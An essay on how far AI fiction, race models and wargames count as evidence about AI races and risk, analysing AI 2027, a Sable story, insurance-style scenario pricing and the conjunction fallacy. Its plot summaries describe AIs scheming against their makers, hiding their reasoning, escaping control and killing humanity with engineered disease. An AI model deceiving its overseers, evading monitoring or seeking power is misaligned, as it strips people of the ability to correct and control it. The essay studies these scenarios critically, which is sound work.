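# Fictional scenarios and simulation games as evidence about AI arms races and AI risk

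## What are these scenarios and games, and when is one of them evidence?

Researchers, officials and AI companies often use invented futures to think about advanced AI. Some write scenarios, which describe how the future might unfold and may be meant to explore a possibility, not to predict that it will happen. Others build small mathematical models, or run games in which a dozen people play the governments and companies of the next decade. Much of this material concerns an AI race, in which companies or states hurry to build advanced AI first and may give up safety to do so. "Arms race" is the usual term when states compete for military or strategic advantage. The fear is that a developer in a hurry will release something dangerous, such as a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

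People invent these futures because the historical record doesn't cover the events they want to understand. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) describes the same problem in military planning. Officials want to know whether Russia will use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but they have no observations to go on, so they often turn to wargames. An AI race is a little easier to study because companies already compete in public view, but nobody has seen such a race end, so anyone who wants to think about the end has to invent it. The invented event can then become fictional evidence, meaning that people treat it as an observation and base a general claim on it.

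### Who decides what happens next

Stories about AI include the Terminator films and AI 2027, a 2025 narrative about a race between an American and a Chinese AI developer. The author of a story alone decides what happens in it, such as whether spies get caught or a treaty holds. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of the ways people imagine the future of AI, Avin (2024) points out that fiction also has to entertain, and that it tends to give AI a body because audiences can picture a robot more easily than a computer network.

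A race model is a mathematical game in which a few idealized competitors choose how much safety to trade for speed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote a well-known one, in which precautions slow each team down and the fastest team wins. The modeler chooses the equations, which then determine the outcome. Readers can test the conclusion's robustness by changing an assumption and redoing the calculation to see whether it still holds, which is much harder to do with a novel.

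In a role-play exercise, people act as decision-makers in a scenario. The players announce what their government or company does, and the facilitator running the exercise decides what happens as a result. In Intelligence Rising, an AI example, teams play states and technology firms. Such a session is also called a tabletop exercise, or a wargame when the subject is conflict. The formats differ a good deal in how much the facilitator has to decide. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes short "decision games" of an hour or two, in which participants answer questions about a prompt and their answers often have no consequences in the game. Full-scale wargames are at the other end of the range. They last for days and can take a year or more to plan.

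Volko Ruhnke, a game designer, argues that every such game is a simplified model of people interacting, and that people are rather good at simulating other people. Live players can therefore try to reproduce behavior that no one has an equation for, such as how a frightened minister acts.

In a simulation played by AI systems, the systems' outputs replace human players' choices. One example is Snow Globe, software that IQT, a non-profit investor serving the US intelligence agencies, has used for exercises on AI incidents. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes how the software can run many fully automated games in a row, more than busy officials would be willing to play. The value of repeating the games depends on whether AI systems choose as people would.

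Many real cases mix these kinds. Snow Globe can also supply AI allies and adversaries for human players. A role-play exercise usually opens with a page or two of story. In a video game such as Universal Paperclips, which Avin includes in the survey, a human makes the choices, but only within rules that a designer coded. In a mixed case, one has to ask who or what determined each event. For example, a war that begins in the opening briefing was chosen by the briefing's writer, so it isn't a result of the players' decisions.

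### Where the methods came from

Scenarios and political games both developed during the Cold War. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defense think tank, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and the magazine strategy+business traces scenario planning back to them. RAND's social scientists then spent much of the 1950s on "political gaming" for the study of foreign affairs. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, valued it as education, as a way to test a strategy before real events did, and as a source of new research problems. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, a talk at the US Army War College, mentioned that people raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games. Scenarios reached business through the oil company Shell. In 1965 Shell installed a computer-driven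 system to discipline its cash-flow planning, and Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, recount that executives soon realized many of their commitments ran well past the system's six-year horizon. Shell also set up a long-term planning activity that year, and Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, say that it drew on Kahn's method. Shell came through that crisis much better than its competitors, and the story made scenario planning popular. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, an article by the planner most associated with Shell's work, relied on how badly ordinary forecasts had failed since the early 1970s to argue for the method. But one famous success is weak evidence for a method, because companies whose scenarios missed the oil crisis do not become case studies.

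### Four claims that need different support

People draw at least four claims from this material, and they slide from one to another easily.

The weakest claim is that an AI race is possible. To support it, someone has to describe one course of events in which every step could happen. A careful story or a single play of a game can do this. The bar is low, but the steps still need checking against what people know from outside the story, because an author can write that a treaty collapsed after secret cheating without knowing whether inspectors would have caught it.

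A story can't establish that an AI arms race is likely, because it describes one of countless possible futures and doesn't show how many of them include a race. The same goes for a game that people play once, which Goldblum and Reddie say represents at best "a" potential future and cannot be taken for the most likely one. Evidence that a race is likely has to come from elsewhere, such as past technological rivalries, what companies and governments are doing now, or forecasters with a track record.

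To claim that a race makes disaster more likely is to compare a world with a race to the same world without one. A story in which a race leads up to a disaster shows only the world with the race. If the racing developers in the story fail to notice that their AI is misaligned, a single unhurried developer might have missed it too. Race models allow the comparison, because the modeler can add a competitor, hold everything else fixed and see how the risk changes. The result holds for the model but may not hold for real companies.

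The final kind of claim is that a given policy would help. This also requires a comparison of outcomes with and without the policy, along with evidence about whether governments would adopt it, whether their rivals would comply, and what problems it would cause elsewhere. A player who announces "we sign the treaty" doesn't have to face an angry legislature or risk losing an election, so a game can show a treaty working while leaving out some of the hardest parts.

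It is also possible to accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may accept that a race is likely but deny that it is dangerous, because they think safety work takes little time. Someone else may think a race is improbable but still want a treaty, because a race could be so bad if it happened. A vivid scenario of a race that ends in catastrophe seems to support all four claims, but it usually offers evidence for only the first.

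### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a game about an AI race ends in conflict in 8 of 10 plays. To judge whether that count is evidence that a real race would tend to end in conflict, we also need to know how probable the same count would have been if a real race would not tend to end that way.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of that result if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

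The first example is a game whose rules produce conflict 80% of the time, whatever the real world is like. The facilitator might roll a ten-sided die at the end and declare war if it lands on one to eight. The chance of exactly 8 conflicts in 10 plays is then about 30% whether the claim is true or false. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so the result is not evidence for or against the claim.

Now take a game that is sensitive to the real world, say because its players know how governments behave and act accordingly. Let conflict have an 80% chance in each play if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, and let the plays be independent of one another. There are 45 ways to choose which 8 of the 10 plays end in conflict, so the two probabilities are:

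- if the claim is true, 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.302
- if the claim is false, 45 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.044

Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of about 6.9. Multiplying a person's earlier odds on the claim by this ratio gives their new odds. Someone who started at 50% should move to about 87%, and someone who started at 10% should move to about 43%. Even after a decent result, the second person should still think the claim is more likely false than true.

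The figure of 6.9 depends heavily on the plays being independent. If the same facilitator runs all ten and has firm views about great powers, the plays will tend to come out alike for reasons unrelated to how great powers actually behave. In the extreme case, where every play follows the first, ten plays provide only as much evidence as one, and one play that ends in conflict has a ratio of only 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6.

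The 80% and the 50% are also made up. Nobody can measure how often an actual AI game would end in conflict in a world where real conflict is unlikely, because there is only one world to play it in. People can still argue about the gap between the two numbers, and the useful question is whether the game could easily have ended differently if the claim were false. It probably couldn't have if the rules reward attack and leave no way to verify an agreement.

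The same test applies to stories. If a novelist would have written a catastrophic ending in any case, because catastrophes sell, then the ending has a ratio of 1. The novel may still contain a good argument about why companies cut corners. That argument deserves the same weight it would have in a memo, and the ending doesn't add to it.

### Built to teach, or built to find something out

Flight simulators confront trainee pilots with far more engine fires than they will ever meet in the air, so nobody uses them to estimate how often engines catch fire. Many games about AI are also built for teaching. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising primarily a teaching tool, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A catastrophe in such a game is part of the intended lesson, so how often players run into one doesn't show how likely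 it is in reality.

Designers distinguish games by their purpose. An earlier paper on the same game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), makes choosing an objective the first step in planning, which can be training, education, exploring futures or some mix of them. Goldblum and Reddie divide the uses of wargames into teaching, exploration and analysis, where analysis means collecting data to answer a specific question. They complain that people run an exploratory game and then report its outcome as if it were analysis.

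Ellie Bartels, a wargaming researcher at RAND, offered a finer division in 2020. It covers games that inform policy, all of which involve collecting data, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarize her four types:

- System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. An AI version would show what specialists expect a race to look like, which is evidence about the specialists first and about races only as far as the specialists are right.
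- Alternative conditions games vary the circumstances in which players decide and compare what they do. Of the four, this type fits the claim that a race makes disaster more likely, since it has the comparison built in.
- Innovation games look for options that nobody has on the table yet. One play is enough to turn up a clever idea for a treaty, and no number of plays of this sort shows that the treaty would work.
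- Evaluation games judge what the players do against a standard. They can bear on whether a policy would help, provided that the standard is a sensible one, and the players cannot vouch for that.

SIGNAL, a game about nuclear conflict that Goldblum and Reddie built with colleagues, is an example of an alternative conditions game. Two scholars had disagreed over whether low-yield nuclear weapons are destabilizing, and there were almost no real cases to consult. In SIGNAL each player holds cards for military capabilities, so the researchers could change which weapons were available, keep the rest of the game the same, and compare results over many runs. They found some support for the view that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely, and that players use them as substitutes for high-yield ones. Repeated games without such a control provide weaker evidence. The facilitators of Intelligence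 Rising drew their published lessons from 43 games, but had no set of games without the race for comparison.

Bartels has been more cautious about what wargames can show. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), she advised officials who want a number to use another method, and to "learn from wargames, rather than prove with wargames." She argues that human decisions depend on too many things for anyone to validate a game the way engineers validate a model of a tank, and that for future weapons there is no real-world data to validate it against. Goldblum and Reddie, however, want to use wargames to estimate the likelihood of a nuclear first strike with and without a given weapon.

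The two positions differ less than they seem to. The rate of nuclear use in a game like SIGNAL means little by itself, since a different scoring rule could double it. The difference between two sets of plays is more reliable, because a quirk that affects both sets equally will often cancel out. External validity is still a problem, because what happens in the game may not happen in the situation it represents. A controlled game about AI could show that players race less when the rules let them inspect each other's data centers, but it would take other evidence to show that a president with an election coming and a real data center to hide would do the same.

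## What can a story about an AI catastrophe establish?

It is harder to treat a story as evidence than a controlled game, because the story's author picks every event. The best-known statement of this problem is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Yudkowsky has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades. More than half the time when he tried to introduce the subject, people brought up the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They reasoned from these stories even though they didn't believe them to be true.

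### Yudkowsky's argument

Storytellers need good plots, which are often unlikely. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hardly any film shows humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and no successor, because it wouldn't be fun to watch. Bostrom thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots.

Yudkowsky thinks correcting for that bias would not be enough, because a novelist has to choose a single line of events, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many. He parodies a story written like a forecast, in which a spaceman carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, while the last 5% covers outcomes too minor to list. A novelist can't write "I don't know," even if the characters are ignorant. The finished story therefore contains dozens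 of guesses, all made with full confidence, and a title like *The Matrix* makes them feel like one idea.

Starting a discussion from a story skips most of the work, which is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. Suppose that picking out one specific future takes 100 bits of information, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely candidates, or roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Each bit of evidence halves the number of candidates. After 98 bits only four remain, and a handful of further bits can make one of them nearly certain. Someone who asks whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, treats that future as one of the last four without having the first 98 bits of evidence. The question also steers the conversation toward a long war between humans and machines, and away from questions such as how many different kinds of mind people could build.

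People also treat remembered fiction like a historical case. They ask "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the war had happened on another planet, though nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the war in the films. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that neither the character nor the hardware existed. He could fairly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's honest forecast.

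An author's choice of what happens in a story can be evidence if the author knows something about the subject. It should then get the same weight as the author's opinion. The reader shouldn't count it twice, once as an opinion and again as an event.

The objection about plots applies less to an analyst who doesn't need a paying audience, though dull scenarios also attract few readers. The objection about single storylines applies to every story, however honest its author. The claim about remembered films is the least secure part of the argument, because it is a claim about psychology that Yudkowsky supports with anecdotes about journalists and himself.

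### What philosophers have said in fiction's defense

David Lewis, in "Truth in Fiction" (1978), asked what makes something true in a story when the text never mentions it. His answer, roughly, was that it is true if it holds in the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and which are otherwise most like our own world (or most like what the author's community believed). So readers can fill gaps in the Sherlock Holmes stories with the actual street plan of London.

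Stories can also help people find mistakes. In "The Speckled Band" Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper climbed down a bell rope, killed its victim and climbed back. Lewis discusses a zoologist's objection that this snake can't climb a rope, so either it reached the bed some other way or Holmes never solved the case. Readers can check a story about AI in the same way. Because the story has to show how its characters get from one event to the next, readers may notice a missing step that they would have overlooked in a general argument.

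In a later postscript, Lewis added that fiction can help us discover what is possible. Someone who doubts that a beggar could be dignified might change their mind after reading a story about one. He accepted that fiction can't replace evidence about the actual world. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't defeat this argument, because a single sequence of events is enough to show that something is possible. But a story that feels coherent may still contain an impossible step. Readers enjoyed the viper story for decades before a zoologist objected to it.

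John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that a thought experiment is an argument with colorful details. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair is heavier than either stone and so should fall faster than either would alone. The same contradiction arises for any two objects of different weights, and one can write it out as premises and a conclusion. On Norton's view, an AI story is worth as much as the argument that remains without the characters. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's complaint that people let the story stand in for the argument.

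Robert Sugden's defense is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky. In "Credible Worlds" (2000), Sugden, an economist, considers Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which mild preferences about neighbors produce sharply divided neighborhoods on a checkerboard. Economists use this imaginary city to infer something about real ones. Sugden thinks they reason much as they would from one real city to another, and that this is justified when the imaginary city is credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about how people behave. Such an inference looks a lot like citing a war on another planet, which Yudkowsky objects to.

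A novelist chooses both the rules and the result, whereas Schelling chose only the rules of his checkerboard, and anyone can move the pieces to check the pattern they produce. An imaginary world can teach us something to the extent that its outcome follows from its starting conditions. In most AI stories, the author calculated a few of the steps and chose many others.

A story can be useful even when its author chose everything that happens in it. It may suggest a hypothesis that nobody had considered, and other people can then look for evidence. It may also make an abstract claim specific enough to dispute. "Competition could cause a loss of control" is hard to argue with, but a story has to include details such as who loses control of what, in which month, and why nobody shuts it down. However, a single famous scenario can also lead people to consider fewer hypotheses. Yudkowsky thinks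 the worst harm of other people's stories is that readers stop using their own imaginations.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent story of this kind, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting program, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises. They ran the exercises themselves, so these are not an independent check.

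The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain builds AIs to speed up its own AI research, and by early 2026 they make its algorithms improve 50% faster. China starts to nationalize its AI research that summer. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March OpenBrain gets Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September Agent-4 is making a year of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned and intends to build a successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. OpenBrain's researchers find worrying but inconclusive signs of this, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of managers and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

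In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve it, and Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart create a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, question them separately, catch them contradicting one another, and shut the system down. They replace it with AIs whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) still arrives in 2028, under the control of a small American committee that may or may not give up that power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast about the sequel, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

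"AI 2027" comes with separate forecasts on computing power, timelines, the speed of later progress, security and AI goals. These forecasts support some steps in the scenario much better than others, as its authors' comments show.

| Step in the story | What it rests on | The authors' own view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress through 2026 | Trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores | Much better grounded than what follows |
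| Superhuman coder in March 2027 | The timelines forecast | 2027 was the most likely single year; Lifland's median was 2030 |
| From there to superintelligence by December 2027 | The forecast of later progress | A pace up to about five times slower or faster is plausible |
| China steals Agent-2 | The security forecast and a worked-out plan for the theft | Security good enough to stop China is unlikely in the near future |
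| Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain | One hypothesis about AI goals, which they picked for concreteness | The literature has no consensus, and Agent-4 might care about humans to some extent |
| Researchers detect the scheming | The authors' choice | It is very plausible that nobody would |
| The slowdown ends well for humans | A search for a hopeful route from the same starting point | It needs optimistic technical assumptions |

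The theft is an example of a step worked out in numbers. The stolen file is about 3 terabytes, and the thieves take it in pieces of about 100 gigabytes from some 25 servers. They keep each server below 1 gigabyte per second so that the traffic doesn't stand out, and at that rate each piece takes a couple of minutes. An engineer who thinks that real monitoring would catch this can use these figures to say exactly where the plan fails.

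The catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends on Agent-4 having hostile goals, the scenario's most important assumption after the speed of progress. Norton's method can be used to see what supports it. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow area where graders can check the answers, an honest claim and one that merely looks honest earn the same score, so training can't be relied on to produce honesty. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on the story's characters. But it shows only that nobody has established the AI's honesty. To conclude that the AI would plot against its makers, one must also assume that habits such as gathering knowledge and influence become goals that override its instructions. *AI 2027* presents this as plausible and says openly that it is a guess.

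Writing out the story in "AI 2027" revealed a condition that its conclusion depends on, and that a general warning about misaligned AI could easily have left out. From March 2027, OpenBrain's AIs reason in long strings of numbers that humans can't read. "AI 2027" concedes that if AIs are still thinking in mostly faithful English when they automate research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the whole story will be more optimistic.

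The story also exposed a gap in its slowdown ending. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could have prepared an escape before the committee voted. In response to this objection, Kokotajlo suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 noticed. He also allowed that the objection might make the slowdown ending less likely. A 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, revisits the assumption that OpenBrain can just shut Agent-4 down. It also gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, whereas the original had a single dominant company.

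As a forecast, *AI 2027* is best treated as testimony from a few well-informed people. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that it depicts roughly their mode, the most likely date for advanced AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely date can still be improbable, and the most likely story built on that date is even less probable. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, writes on its *About Us* page that April 2027 is the last period in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Agent-4, the leak, the vote and both endings come after that.

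### What the critics of AI 2027 dispute

The most technical criticism concerned the predicted date of the superhuman coder. "AI 2027" based that date on data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AIs can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled human. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. One version of the model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next ones take 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The model therefore predicts that AIs will be able to complete tasks of unlimited length within 40 months, whether the tasks they can complete at the start take a human one second or one hour.

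The story was specific enough for critics to check and correct. In June 2025, a physicist who writes under a pseudonym argued that the forecast depended mostly on an assumed acceleration with little evidence behind it, and that a curve on the website didn't match the model. The authors defended some acceleration, arguing that going from one-year to two-year tasks should require fewer new skills than earlier doublings did. They accepted other points. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced the graph because they had made a mistake in producing the curve.

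Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that in the scenario's race ending the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. A world with the medicine and engineering of the story's 2030 should also have better air filtering, faster detection of new diseases and more secure computers, which would make a secret plague much harder to carry out. The plot has a partial answer, since by that point people have handed much of their defense to the AI that wants to get rid of them. But that answer works only if one AI, or two working together, controls nearly everything. Buterin's objection is much stronger when there are several rival AIs of similar strength, so the closer competition in the 2026 follow-up is a substantive change.

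Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that change would come as fast as it does in *AI 2027*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly and dangerous uses demand long testing. But the acceleration in *AI 2027* happens inside a single company that doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks. The scenario also includes bottlenecks within that company. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The story can't establish whether 50 is still far too high, since that depends on how research works. The two sides later published a joint article on what they agree about, including that very strong AI, if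 someone built and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology.

In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. It is a proposal, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the team, as wanting the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." The sequel can show what such a deal would have to include, but not that governments would sign one, since the same team has also written a future in which they don't. In the slowdown ending of the earlier *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss verified limits in December 2027, but neither side wants to be seen giving in, and nothing comes of the talks.

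### The story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eighteen years after his essay, Yudkowsky published a fictional catastrophe of his own in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. The middle part of the book is about an AI called Sable, which escapes the control of the company that made it, spreads copies of itself, and acquires money and human helpers. Eventually it releases an engineered disease, and humanity does not survive.

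Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one way events could go, and they expect the real path to be different. They claim confidence only in the ending. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. They use the story to make an abstract danger concrete, after arguing in earlier chapters that the danger is real.

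Most of this fits the 2007 essay. The book doesn't start from the story, so Sable doesn't replace the work of finding which possibilities deserve attention, and the authors don't ask anyone to treat the details as a forecast. But under a harsher principle in the essay, any influence on our beliefs that isn't evidence makes them worse on average. Sable is meant to influence readers and isn't evidence. A year later, a reader may well remember Sable better than the argument from the earlier chapters, and then reason "as happened with Sable," just as Yudkowsky's acquaintances did with *The Terminator*.

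The chess comparison is also limited, because we know that a chess program will try to win: its programmers built it to. The main dispute about advanced AI is whether it would act against us at all. That is assumed in the story, so the argument for it has to come from the earlier chapters.

### Dismissing a risk because it sounds like science fiction

A film about a robot uprising isn't evidence that one will happen, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the possibility either. Science fiction writers have imagined so many futures that almost any development will resemble one of them. In Damon Knight's "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man wins an art competition with a picture that a machine drew. In 2022, an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Faster-than-light travel and antigravity also appear in many stories, and nobody is close to achieving either.

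People who call AI risk science fiction often have a reasonable objection in mind. They may mean that the danger requires several inventions that so far exist only in stories, and that people who find the danger obvious probably absorbed the idea from films. The first point is a good one, and it should lead to a list of what each scenario requires. *AI 2027* requires AIs that automate AI research, goals that conflict with their makers' wishes, and monitoring that fails, and people can look for evidence on each of these. The point about films is weaker, because it explains why someone might believe in the risk without good reason but doesn't rebut someone who can give good reasons.

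### Dark speculation

One response to Yudkowsky's objection about single lines is to have some people write the stories and others estimate the probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, modeled on insurance. In 2024 the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sent insurers a short story and asked each to estimate its losses. At 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, and a light wind carries the cesium about 10 kilometers northeast. No such attack has happened, but given the place, time and wind, an insurer can work out which of its customers would be affected.

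Carpenter and colleagues think that AI risk analysis gets stuck even earlier than the usual trouble with probabilities. An analyst can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. People also tend to treat the worst thing on record as the worst thing possible, a habit that the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. The proposed procedure is meant to move events from the unimagined to the imagined:

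1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit, writes one detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also watch real events and update their estimates.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
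6. It writes another story, and the cycle starts again.

A useful story in this system includes at least one point at which a person or a machine could have prevented the disaster by acting differently. That helps people who want to reduce the risk and people who want to estimate it.

In the simplest mathematical model, catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss over a period is the rate multiplied by the average loss and the length of the period. For example, a hypothetical catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a cost of $200 billion adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who used only the historical record would enter zero, because the catastrophe has never happened. The method can also reduce alarm, since people may assign a frightening story a very low probability when they have to estimate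 it.

Separating the two jobs is an improvement, because people who have spent months on a plot are badly placed to judge how likely it is. But the underwriters lack the decades of claims data for AI catastrophes that they have for house fires. If their probability in the example is ten times too high or too low, the answer could be $20 million or $2 billion. They also can't price the story as written, because the chance of a bomb at that exact corner on that exact Tuesday is almost zero. They have to decide which broader class of events the story represents. Two stories may then cover overlapping classes, and adding up their risks would count some disasters twice. The writers also still choose what to imagine, and if they all draw on the same films, the underwriters will get the same few catastrophes to price.

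*AI 2027* partly followed this arrangement. The AI Futures Project credits FutureSearch, a forecasting company, with independent forecasts of timelines, the speed of later progress and revenue. These steps already had the most data. The credits list no independent estimate of the chance that an AI like Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

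## Why do vivid scenarios seem more likely than they are?

Reading a catastrophe story can distort an underwriter's estimate of its probability. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to be true. Yet added details often make people think the story is more probable. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with questions about elections, diplomacy and made-up people.

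### The arithmetic of a long story

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% per step, it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time may find each one plausible, and so believe a story that has only an 11% chance of coming true. If one reader gives each step a 90% chance and another gives each 80%, their estimates for the whole story differ by a factor of about three.

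The probability of each step should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Thieves are more likely to go after an AI model that has already transformed research than one that hasn't, so a theft might have a 30% chance as things stand and an 80% chance if the first half of the story has come true. Multiplying estimates that ignore the earlier steps, like the 30%, gives a probability for the whole story that is far too low.

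Under the conjunction rule, the probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability that A happens, because every case of both is also a case of A. People who rate "A and B" as more probable than A commit the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 115 students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a survey of men in British Columbia. They found that 58% thought it more probable that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When another 90 people were asked instead about Mr. F. having had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. being over 55, only 29% made the error. A man's age helps explain his own heart attack but not a stranger's, so this explanatory link seems to be responsible for much of the error.

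Adding a motive has a similar effect. Another 171 students read about John P., a secretive importer under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by probability. For half of them, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For the rest, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that John P. was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. The version with the motive must be less probable because it excludes revenge, self-defense and every other reason. Scenario writers often supply motives. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 deceives its makers to build a successor loyal to itself, which is easier to believe than a bare statement that an AI deceives its makers.

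The students may have misread the question, taking "heart attack" to mean "heart attack, but not over 55." Tversky and Kahneman tested this possibility with a bet that didn't mention probability. They planned to roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and students could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does. But 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer one, apparently because it looked more typical of a mostly green die.

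### The forecasters in Istanbul

The experiment closest to scenario planning took place in July 1982, when Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Other questions, including one for 245 students in Canada, had the same design. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.

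| Outcome in 1983 | Cause added in the second version | Who answered | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US–Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

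The forecasters gave the Polish story more than three times the probability of the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suspect the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who reads about a big drop in consumption thinks of high prices anyway. If so, a scenario sways people most when it supplies a cause they would not have thought of themselves.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual broke the conjunction rule. The inconsistency between the two groups' answers shows that a story can change experts' estimates a great deal, but we can't tell from it which group was closer to the truth. Perhaps the invasion made a break in relations seem too likely, or perhaps the first group overlooked a realistic route to a break and the second group's question reminded them of it. Poland was under martial law that summer, so the analysts had surely heard of the crisis, but they may not have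 connected it with diplomatic relations. Neither event happened in 1983, but that was the likely outcome whether the true probability was 0.14% or 0.47%.

Tversky and Kahneman explain how adding a cause could make a scenario seem more likely than it is. People more naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. If Soviet troops had entered Poland, a break in US-Soviet relations would have been quite likely. People may start from that high probability and not lower it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion was. AI scenarios can lead readers to make the same mistake. If an AI is hostile, smarter than its makers and in charge of their computer security, its makers are probably in trouble. A reader can agree with that and still think such an AI is very unlikely to exist by 2027.

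### When many paths lead to the same outcome

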